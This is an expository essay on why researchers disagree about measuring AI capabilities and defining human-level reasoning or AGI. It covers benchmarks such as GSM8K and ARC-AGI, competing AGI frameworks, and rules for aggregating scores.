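# The lack of scientific consensus on measuring AI capabilities and on settling contested concepts such as human-level reasoning

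## What it takes to measure an AI capability

Measuring an AI capability means finding out what an AI system can do, such as solve equations or repair a faulty program, under stated conditions. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare systems by their scores. They rarely dispute the scores themselves, but they disagree about whether a score shows that a system reasons or has reached human level. They have no shared definition of either and no agreed way to test for them, so two researchers who have both done their work properly can draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

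Length is easy to measure. Anyone can see which of two rods is longer by putting them side by side, and the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts how early measurement theorists proved that these two operations, ordering and joining, are enough to justify assigning numbers to lengths and adding them. Temperature is harder to measure because stacking warm objects does not add their temperatures. A thermometer instead measures temperature indirectly, through the volume of a column of mercury. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is also not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

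Reasoning has no agreed counterpart to the mercury in a thermometer. No known law relates the amount of reasoning in a system to a quantity that an instrument could register, and a rise from 40 to 50 per cent on a test may not represent as much improvement as a rise from 85 to 95. Measurement theorists disagree about whether psychological attributes can be measured at all. Social scientists call an abstract quality that they can measure only through its effects a construct. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) compares AI evaluators to political scientists who measure democracy or ideology, because neither group has a directly observable, universally accepted answer to check its measurements against.

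### Capability and performance

A score records performance, which is what a system did on one occasion with one set of instructions. People infer capability from that performance. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated competence from performance in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance can overstate or understate competence, as when a student passes an exam by cheating or panics and fails despite knowing the material.

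Language models can also pass a test without having the capability it is meant to measure, or fail it despite having that capability. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the example of a model that is told to output 57 whatever comes next and is then asked for 23 plus 34. Its answer is correct but is no evidence that it can add. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test of whether a model can track another person's false belief. A model that cannot reply in the required format may still assign the higher probability to the right completion, so it may fail only because of the format.

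Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They define the word precisely for systems that may not literally try to do anything. To show what the definition has to rule out, they use the example of Kevin, who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct call could be luck, and a wrong call in bad light does not show that he lacks the skill. A perfect record also proves little if he had already memorised the labels for those vases.

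Other researchers use different criteria for deciding whether a model has a capability. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is present when average performance stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) judges each task separately and requires the probability of success to pass a threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. A model that solves each problem of a certain type 30 per cent of the time could have the capability under the first definition if the baseline were 5 per cent, but would lack it under the second if the threshold were 50 per cent. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar test items and treats a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

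Human scores also measure performance, which can differ from capability. *H-ARC* (2024) tested people on a set of abstract puzzles and warns that its average scores reflect what a paid internet worker typically achieves at the given rate of pay. Better incentives or a broader sample might have changed those averages.

### From phenomenon to claim

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe four steps in benchmarking. Researchers choose a phenomenon, represent it with a task, score the task with a metric, and use the score to support a claim about the phenomenon. Turning the concept into concrete tasks and a score is called operationalisation. A test's construct validity is the degree to which the score supports the claim.

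Their worked example is GSM8K, in which the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) describe how they had people write 8,500 problems and set 1,000 of them aside for testing. In one problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five, and the task is to work out how many cans are left. The answer is 14, but the solution printed in the paper mistakenly adds an extra 3 to the cans drunk and arrives at 11. Each problem takes between two and eight steps, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. GSM8K no longer separates the best systems, a condition called saturation, but its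 history illustrates the problems that can arise at each link of the chain.

The first step is to define the phenomenon being measured, such as mathematical reasoning. Education researchers disagree about what mathematical reasoning is, and Wallach and colleagues point out that benchmark makers start from different ideas of it, such as "problem-solving abilities" for the competition problems in MATH and possible contributions to mathematical research for FrontierMath. GSM8K problems require a sequence of elementary calculations. A researcher who thinks mathematical reasoning begins with proof could fairly object that GSM8K tests careful calculation instead. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the word "reasoning" itself, which has several reasonable definitions, so it is often unclear what should be measured.

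Researchers who agree on what they want to measure can still disagree about which task to use. A word problem tests reading as well as arithmetic, and a model can train on problems of the same type. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extended their trend line, naively by their own account, and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80 per cent of GSM8K, about 57,000 times as many as the largest model they tested. In 2023 *TinyGSM* reported small models that scored above 80 per cent. The researchers had another model generate many GSM8K-style problems with solutions written as short programs. Training on these raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6 to 68.2 per cent, and adding a verifier, a second model that picks the most promising of several solutions, raised it above 80 per cent.

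The 80 per cent score in *TinyGSM* could mean that the small models learned to reason in steps, or just that they learned to do well on GSM8K. It is also not quite comparable to the 80 per cent in Cobbe and colleagues' forecast, which assumed a different method, with one answer per problem and no verifier.

Researchers also have to choose a metric. Exact match is easy to compute and requires little judgment, and 81.3 per cent of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use it at least in part. But it ignores how the system reached its answer, and Cobbe and colleagues concede that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. That is acceptable if only correct answers are needed, but it gives researchers grounds to score the steps as well when they want to know whether the system reasons.

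A score also depends on the conditions under which the system answers. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) used the same problems and made models do their own arithmetic. Cobbe's team also found that letting a verifier choose among 100 attempts helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. When they trained a mid-sized model to state its answer without writing out the steps, its score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent. These choices raise the question of what counts as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin count only the core mathematical function as the model, and treat everything around it as test conditions. But people who use the finished product use the model together with its harness, the software that sets its tools, its memory and how it receives a task. They have little reason to care which part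 did the arithmetic.

The last step is to decide what the score shows. A score of 97 per cent supports the claim that a system can solve most problems like those on the test. Whether it also supports the claim that the system reasons mathematically depends on every earlier choice. Even the claim that the system has mastered school arithmetic may be too strong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that researchers tend to blame the last few errors on faulty questions and move on to harder tests, although some of those errors are genuine failures by the model. The paper therefore distinguishes the hardest tasks a model can perform from the hardest it can perform consistently without error.

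### Facts, measurement and meaning

Disagreements about a capability call for different remedies, depending on what people disagree about.

Some disagreements about AI capabilities are about facts, such as what the system did and whether it was right. *KisMATH* (2025) examined cases in 1,000 GSM8K test problems where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the answer key. It found nine ambiguous questions and eleven wrong answers in the key, close to the error rate of under 2 per cent that Cobbe and colleagues had estimated. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports further invalid questions that an earlier clean-up had missed. When the key is wrong, a correct answer can be recorded as a failure, but redoing the calculation settles the dispute. Ambiguous questions are harder to settle because two careful readers can give different answers and both be right.

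Researchers can agree on a model's test scores and still disagree about what the test measures. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models match or beat average human performance on letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool. As Millière and Rathkopf's account of the exchange shows, both sides accept the scores but disagree about whether the shuffled puzzle measures analogy or counting. An experiment could help, for instance by doing the counting for the model and leaving it only the analogy.

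Disputes about meaning are harder to end. Imagine a system that outperforms specialists at every desk job but has no body. Whether it is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, human-level ability, depends on the definition, even if everyone agrees on what it can do. It fails the "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. It may qualify under a Google DeepMind framework that leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that choosing what to include expresses a view of which tasks matter, because "intelligence" both describes a thing and rates it. More test results will not settle that disagreement.

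Real disputes often mix arguments about the definition with arguments about the instrument. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to separate the two, because when tests based on different definitions give different results, the gap could come from the definitions, from faults in the tests, or from both. The dispute over the letter puzzles could likewise shift from the test to the definition of analogy, if someone insists that keeping track of positions is part of analogy.

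### An old problem

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" He declined to define its terms by ordinary usage, since that would leave the answer to something like a Gallup poll. He called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

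In present terms, Turing replaced a construct, thinking, with an operationalisation, success in the imitation game. He acknowledged a very strong objection, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but do it so differently from a person that it loses the game. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Success could therefore count as evidence that a machine thinks, but failure would not show that it doesn't. He also admitted that opinions would differ on whether the substitution was appropriate, and he expected usage to change enough by the end of the twentieth century that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Some people do speak that way now, but others still contradict them.

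*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy: eighteen from dictionaries and other collective sources, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers. A model that does well on difficult tests but learns nothing after training could count as intelligent under Marvin Minsky's definition, "the ability to solve hard problems", but not under Roger Schank's, "getting better over time". In the 1920s, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure, which makes every such test valid by definition.

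Legg and Hutter thought that many of the definitions expressed the same idea in different words. From their common features, they derived their own definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They granted that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct. Theirs is general enough to cover people, animals and machines, but anyone who builds a test from it must still decide which goals and environments to include, and so faces the same kind of choices that caused problems for GSM8K.

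### Who needs an answer

Scientists can accept several definitions as long as each study states its own. They want to explain how a system succeeds, so they care a great deal whether the model had already seen the test material. A company deciding whether to use a system has a narrower question. Harding and Sharadin observe that if the job is to sort reviews of romantic comedies, the test should contain plenty of those reviews, and the company doesn't first need to settle whether the system truly understands them.

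Legislators have to define their terms before they have seen the systems those terms will cover. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell notes that varying definitions of AGI could change how policies apply, and the computer scientist Pei Wang calls a regulation that fits every definition "simply impossible". Legislators can also need a different level of proof than buyers do. A buyer wants a system that succeeds nearly every time, but Harding and Sharadin point out that a single success may be cause for concern when the capability is harmful.

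Courts rule on what particular parties did in the past, and they cannot leave open the question of what counts. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a model that reproduces its training data, which matters for both copyright and privacy. Measuring this requires deciding how long a matching passage must be to count, such as 30 or 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and whether a translation counts. A scientist can publish the results under each rule, but a judge deciding a copyright claim has to pick one.

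## Choosing a definition of human-level ability

Anyone claiming that an AI system has reached human level must first decide what counts as human level. The main proposals use different criteria: doing many tasks well, matching people on intelligence tests, learning new skills quickly, or doing work that earns money. A system can therefore meet one definition and fail another.

### Breadth and depth

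In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind guess that 100 AI experts would give 100 related but different definitions of AGI. They review nine definitions, from Turing's imitation game to the view that the chatbots of 2023 already qualified. They propose rating systems on two axes, performance and generality, instead of setting a single threshold. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, the comparison group includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

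| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
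| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

These placements date from 2023 and early 2024. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching the required performance on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. The chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues judged them only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. Physical tasks add to a system's generality but are not required, and the system need not think as people do.

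The grid's main advantage is that it accommodates competing definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues place the view that chatbots were already AGI at the Emerging level, several older definitions at Competent, and OpenAI's definition, which concerns paid work, at Virtuoso. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may have different rows in mind but agree about the systems themselves. The labels cause confusion, however, because every row of the general column except the first and last has "AGI" in its name. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes current systems as not reaching any level of genuine AGI under the framework, although the grid lists ChatGPT as Emerging AGI.

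A bigger difficulty is that nobody can yet use the grid to rate a general system reproducibly. Two laboratories could accept the framework and still put the same system on different rows, because Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark and leave open which tasks belong in the test, what share of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since individual people are inconsistent too.

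The paper proposes that people from many disciplines and organisations help choose the tasks, and that testers keep adding new ones. Failing several tasks that people can typically do would rule a system out. Passing the great majority, including new ones, would be enough for practical purposes, because any remaining failures would be too unusual to matter. This is a sensible plan, but until someone carries it out, the grid provides terms for describing a system's ability but no procedure for deciding which of them apply.

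The two columns are also coarse. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the columns allow a system to be only narrow or general, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) has five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. This helps classify a system that can write, translate and program but can't plan a journey. It also requires someone to decide when two tasks are different enough to count separately.

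### A profile from intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses more than a century of psychological research on human abilities to fill in what the DeepMind grid leaves open. It defines an AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which it calls the most empirically validated model of human cognition. The theory's founders gave people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well or badly. Each group points to a broad ability, such as visual processing, made up of narrower ones, such as finding a path through a maze.

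Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten domains and give each a tenth of the total score. A score of 100 per cent means AGI. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
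| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the questions are easy for people. To test memory storage, an examiner might show the system a photograph and ask, "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?" GPT-5 could solve calculus problems, but both models scored zero on memory storage because they kept no appreciable memory of new experiences.

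Testing abilities one at a time can expose weaknesses that tests of whole tasks miss. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. A model without long-term memory can reread an entire project each time it gets a question, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. A user who gets the right answer may well not care, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context, so a forecaster who mistakes the workaround for memory will expect AGI too soon.

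It is less clear that the ten domains are the right ones for a machine. The theory describes which abilities go together in people, and that pattern lets an examiner infer a broad ability from a few short tasks. A language model need not show the same pattern. Morris and colleagues had already warned that traditional psychological tests might lack construct validity for computing systems. Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, by tying the definition to descriptions of tasks rather than fixed sets of questions. Graders can use the best test available at the time, reword questions that a model may have seen, and treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. This makes it harder to pass by memorising the test, but it doesn't show that abilities group together in a machine as they do in a person.

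*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) usefully distinguishes the theory from its use. Psychologists didn't design the theory to produce a verdict on AI, which protects it from the suspicion that it was built to favor one. The adapted tests, the weights and the rule for passing came later, and whoever chose them should disclose and defend them.

Small choices of this kind can change the score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a list of sixteen broad abilities by Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. The definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities on that list, such as smell and touch. It also splits McGrew's single ability of storing and retrieving long-term memories into two domains. Merging those two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise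 GPT-5's score from 57 to 61 per cent on the same answers, and would leave GPT-4's at about 28. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

### Ten faculties and a sample of people

A Google DeepMind group that included three of the 2023 grid's creators returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that existing attempts, including *A Definition of AGI*, don't cover the whole of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

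The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of private, independently checked tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

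The two psychological frameworks divide the mind differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a full domain, and GPT-5 lost seven points on it. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would measure speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues treat metacognition and social cognition as faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues give neither its own domain and spread social skills across knowledge, vision and reasoning. Switching from the Hendrycks framework to DeepMind's would therefore help a slow but thoughtful system and hurt a fast one that can't tell when it is guessing.

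DeepMind's approach has the advantage of defining "human level" by the results of actual people. It also shows that a standard that sounds modest can be demanding. One of Burnell and colleagues' hypothetical systems scores above the human median in all ten faculties, which they describe as matching at least half of the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median in every one. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be larger, but still well below half. A system with the profile of a typical person, strong in some faculties and weak in others, would fall short of the standard.

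The protocol also needs tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, where Burnell and colleagues found large gaps. Many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. DeepMind tried to fill the gaps with a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for tests in those four areas and in executive functions, with entries due by 16 April and results on 1 June.

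The entries show how a task can test a particular faculty. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one that tests planning by asking models to draw up staff rotas. A program can compute the best possible rota, so each answer is scored from 0 to 100 instead of pass or fail. The average score over all models fell from 81.5 on small rotas to 28.6 on large ones. Turn Bench, which won the executive functions prize, consists of simple games whose goal or rules may change halfway through. In one game, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by the benchmark's co-creator, describes a model that started a farm too late to finish it, identified this as a critical mistake, and then kept building.

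Five people tried Turn Bench and found the games trivial. That suggests the models lack something, but five testers are far from the representative sample that the protocol requires. The co-creator also admits that the games don't closely resemble real work and that the results are not known to be stable when the prompt changes. The judging also drew complaints. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece, repeats an allegation from an online forum that an AI produced a winning entry. The piece gives no evidence about the entry's quality, and an AI could in principle write a valid test.

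The contest therefore produced candidate tests for the first stage of the protocol, but the human sample has yet to be collected. DeepMind's next public benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, instead uses 544 prompts to test reliability (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It aims to find out whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A system could do well on all ten faculties and still do badly on this benchmark.

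### Learning from little

The definitions so far judge a system by what it can do and ignore how it learned to do it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet instead defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. He rejects skill alone as the measure because developers can produce it for almost any task with enough training data. If one program learns to play a new game well in twenty rounds and another needs twenty million to reach the same level, a test of skill can't distinguish them, but most people would call the first one cleverer.

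He expresses the idea as a formula. Roughly, for each task, a system's skill counts for more when the task differs greatly from anything the system has encountered before. The formula divides this weighted skill by the sum of the system's priors (the knowledge built into it at the start) and its experience of the task. The sys­tem's intelligence is the average of the results over a stated range of tasks, called the scope. A system therefore scores low if the answers were built into it or if it needed extensive practice.

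Nobody can compute that formula for a real model, because there is no common unit for measuring a person's childhood experience and a model's training. Chollet's practical substitute was the ARC puzzles, later called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, which limits how much practice helps. The puzzles use only concepts that people acquire early in life, such as objects and counting, which is meant to make comparisons between solvers fairer.

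The latest version replaces the grids with small interactive environments. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system beats the test when it solves a private set of environments it has never seen, using on average no more actions than people do. The number of actions is a proxy for several kinds of efficiency, because a system that takes fewer actions uses less data about the environment and is less exposed to its dangers.

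However, efficiency depends on which resource one counts. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand. A count of actions leaves out the computation between moves, so a program that runs a data centre for an hour before every move could score the same as a person who glances at the screen. The designers call their choice "opinionated" and defend it by arguing that actions can be compared directly between people and machines. That is a fair reason to count actions, but anyone paying for the computation will also want a measure of it.

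*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An experienced doctor who has become slow to learn new techniques still makes good diagnoses, and patients would not call the doctor unintelligent. Chollet replies that intelligence is a process and skill is its output, so the diagnoses are evidence of learning that took place long ago. This is consistent, but under his definition a system that does most human jobs well can still count as unintelligent if it learned them slowly enough.

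### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in nearly the opposite way, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a system learned or whether its abilities resemble a person's. Morris and colleagues see two advantages in the definition. It concerns what systems can do rather than how they do it, and economic value offers a potential yardstick. Whether a system meets the definition also matters to nearly everybody, since such a system could replace a large share of the workforce.

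Economic value is a poor guide to intelligence, though. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price, and that a capable system could earn nothing because the law forbids its use. A system can also change the standard used to measure it. If software does a job almost for free, the job's market value collapses, and "most economically valuable work" comes to mean whatever the software still can't do.

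Testing whether a system could do paid work, without waiting to see what it earns, can avoid much of this. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

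A score above 50 per cent would not by itself satisfy the charter. The index covers remote projects, while the charter mentions neither remote nor physical work. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not have robots in mind, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. Matching one professional on a project also falls short of outperforming people, and half of the projects in a sample may not represent half of the economy's work by value. Even so, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent is relevant to the charter's definition in a way that no intelligence test result could be, because each success is a finished piece of work that a client could use.

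Several people, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, worked on both *Remote Labor Index* and *A Definition of AGI*, and they treat the two questions separately. They reserve the term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Under their definitions, AGI could arrive before or after Replacement AI. Under the charter's definition, the two arrivals would be much the same event.

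### Adding up the scores

Every definition that covers more than one ability also needs a rule for combining the results. A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an average of 90 but a minimum score of 0. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is also 0 because a single zero makes the whole product zero. If the pass mark is 80, the system passes by the first rule and fails by the other two.

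The rules respond very differently as the weak domain improves:

| Score in the tenth domain | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 1 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 50 |

A single point in the tenth domain raises the geometric mean from 0 to 63, so a trivial improvement or a generous grader can change the result this much. The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. A second system that scores 60 in every domain gets 60 under all three rules. It ranks below the lopsided system on the average and above it on the minimum. On the geometric mean, it ranks above the lopsided system if that system's weak score is 0, but below it if the weak score is 1.

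If no domain can exceed 100, the average, the minimum and the geometric mean reach 100 only when every domain does. *A Definition of AGI* sets its threshold at exactly 100 per cent, so the choice of rule doesn't affect whether a system is an AGI, only how close it seems to be. By the average, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. By the minimum or the geometric mean, both scored 0 because both had 0 for memory storage, so these two rules show none of the rapid progress made in the two years between the models.

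Hendrycks and colleagues use a sum as their headline score, although they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is an argument for using the minimum. They warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* holds that the definition requires parity across the full profile, so the systems in the 2025 study don't pass.

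Other researchers have built strictness into the scoring formula. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system by its worst result in each family of abilities, and the system advances a level only if it passes a threshold in every family. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the results of rules ranging from lenient to strict, so a system with uneven abilities loses marks but doesn't necessarily score zero.

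Definitions that don't mention averages still need a rule for combining results across tasks. *Levels of AGI* requires a given level of performance on most tasks, so a lopsided system could qualify, unless its weak domain is learning new skills and the testers require that ability. *Remote Labor Index* measures the share of projects completed to standard, so a system can score well while failing every project of one type, if enough of the projects are of other types.

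The right rule for combining scores depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. It often can when a person supervises the tool. A translation program loses little from having no sense of rhythm, and its user can repeat yesterday's instructions if it forgets them. A system meant to work alone for a month has no user to remind it, so its lowest score better indicates the risk of failure. Because "human-level" doesn't specify either use, people who agree on all ten scores can still disagree about the total.

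### Doing without a definition

One response is to stop looking for the correct definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard choosing a definition as choosing values, so they want decisions about what machine intelligence should be to depend on context and to include the people it will affect. A system for a hospital ward and one for a trading floor would then have different goals, and nurses and patients would help set the hospital system's goals.

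*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Blili-Hamelin and a larger group, turns this into advice for researchers. One of the six traps it describes is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word believe they are working towards the same thing. The definitions in the paper's table differ enough to make this a concern: one requires flexibility and reliability comparable to human intelligence, while another requires every human cognitive skill at a level above that of the smartest people. The paper proposes replacing the single goal with several specific ones, which people can debate and test separately.

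People with quite different worries support the proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls the term AGI "not very useful" and advises governments to watch for three dangerous capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It notes that a system could threaten national security but fail to qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes. *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks published later the same year, still lists AIs that could cause a pandemic or wage cyberwarfare as separate categories, which might arrive before or after AGI.

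Specific goals, such as "expert-level virology", make the problem of definition smaller but don't remove it, because each still needs tasks, a comparison group and a pass mark. Virologists are more likely to agree on what a competent colleague can do in a laboratory than philosophers are to agree on general intelligence, and a mistake in defining one capability doesn't affect the definitions of others.

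Defenders of the broad term reply that a rough target can be good enough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might progress from human-level to far superhuman ability, uses a deliberately inexact definition of AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. According to the paper, intelligence lies on a continuum, so an argument about the direction of AI progress needs no precise boundary. Similarly, people discuss the causes of poverty without agreeing on the income at which it begins. Morris and colleagues argue that even an imperfect attempt at measurement forces researchers to say what they are aiming for.

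How precise a definition needs to be depends on its use. A forecast that AI will pass from below human level to far above it within ten years means much the same under any of the five definitions. But the meaning of a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028 depends on the definition, because a system could by then finish most freelance projects, yet still need far more practice than a person to learn a new game and remember nothing from the day before.

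## Turning a concept into a valid test

A researcher who has chosen a definition of reasoning or general intelligence still has to write questions that fit it and show that the scores measure what it describes. Political scientists and psychologists have worked on both problems for decades, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods. Researchers can use these methods to find faults in a test, but they still have to choose the definition themselves.

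### Making the definition precise

Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001) divides measurement into four levels, often using democracy as an example. The background concept is the full range of meanings people give a term. The systematised concept is the specific version a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and scores are the results. A researcher might define democracy as rule by leaders whom all adults can vote out, use as an indicator whether more than one party stood at the last election, and score each country 1 if so and 0 if not.

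The levels help locate a disagreement. A critic who says that a country without a free press is not a democracy objects to the definition, while one who says that sham opposition parties can distort the indicator accepts the definition but objects to the measurement. Adcock and Collier would judge a test only against the definition its maker adopted and treat arguments about the background concept as important but separate.

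They also warn against resting a definition on what the concept "really" means. In the debate over whether democracy is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, they found too many claims that the concept itself ruled out one of the answers. Disputes about AGI can run into the same problem, since OpenAI's charter sets a threshold and DeepMind's grid has several levels. By this reasoning, neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to the true meaning of AGI, and each has to explain what its definition is useful for.

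Wallach and colleagues apply the four levels to AI and call the narrowing of the concept systematisation. They require the finished definition to name things an observer could look for and state how to combine them into a measurement. Their main example is a test of how much a system's output demeans social groups. The researchers first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then search the literature for linguistic patterns that make text demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They define a count for each pattern and add the counts. After defining the measure, they decide who will do the counting, which could be sociolinguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers, and write instructions for them.

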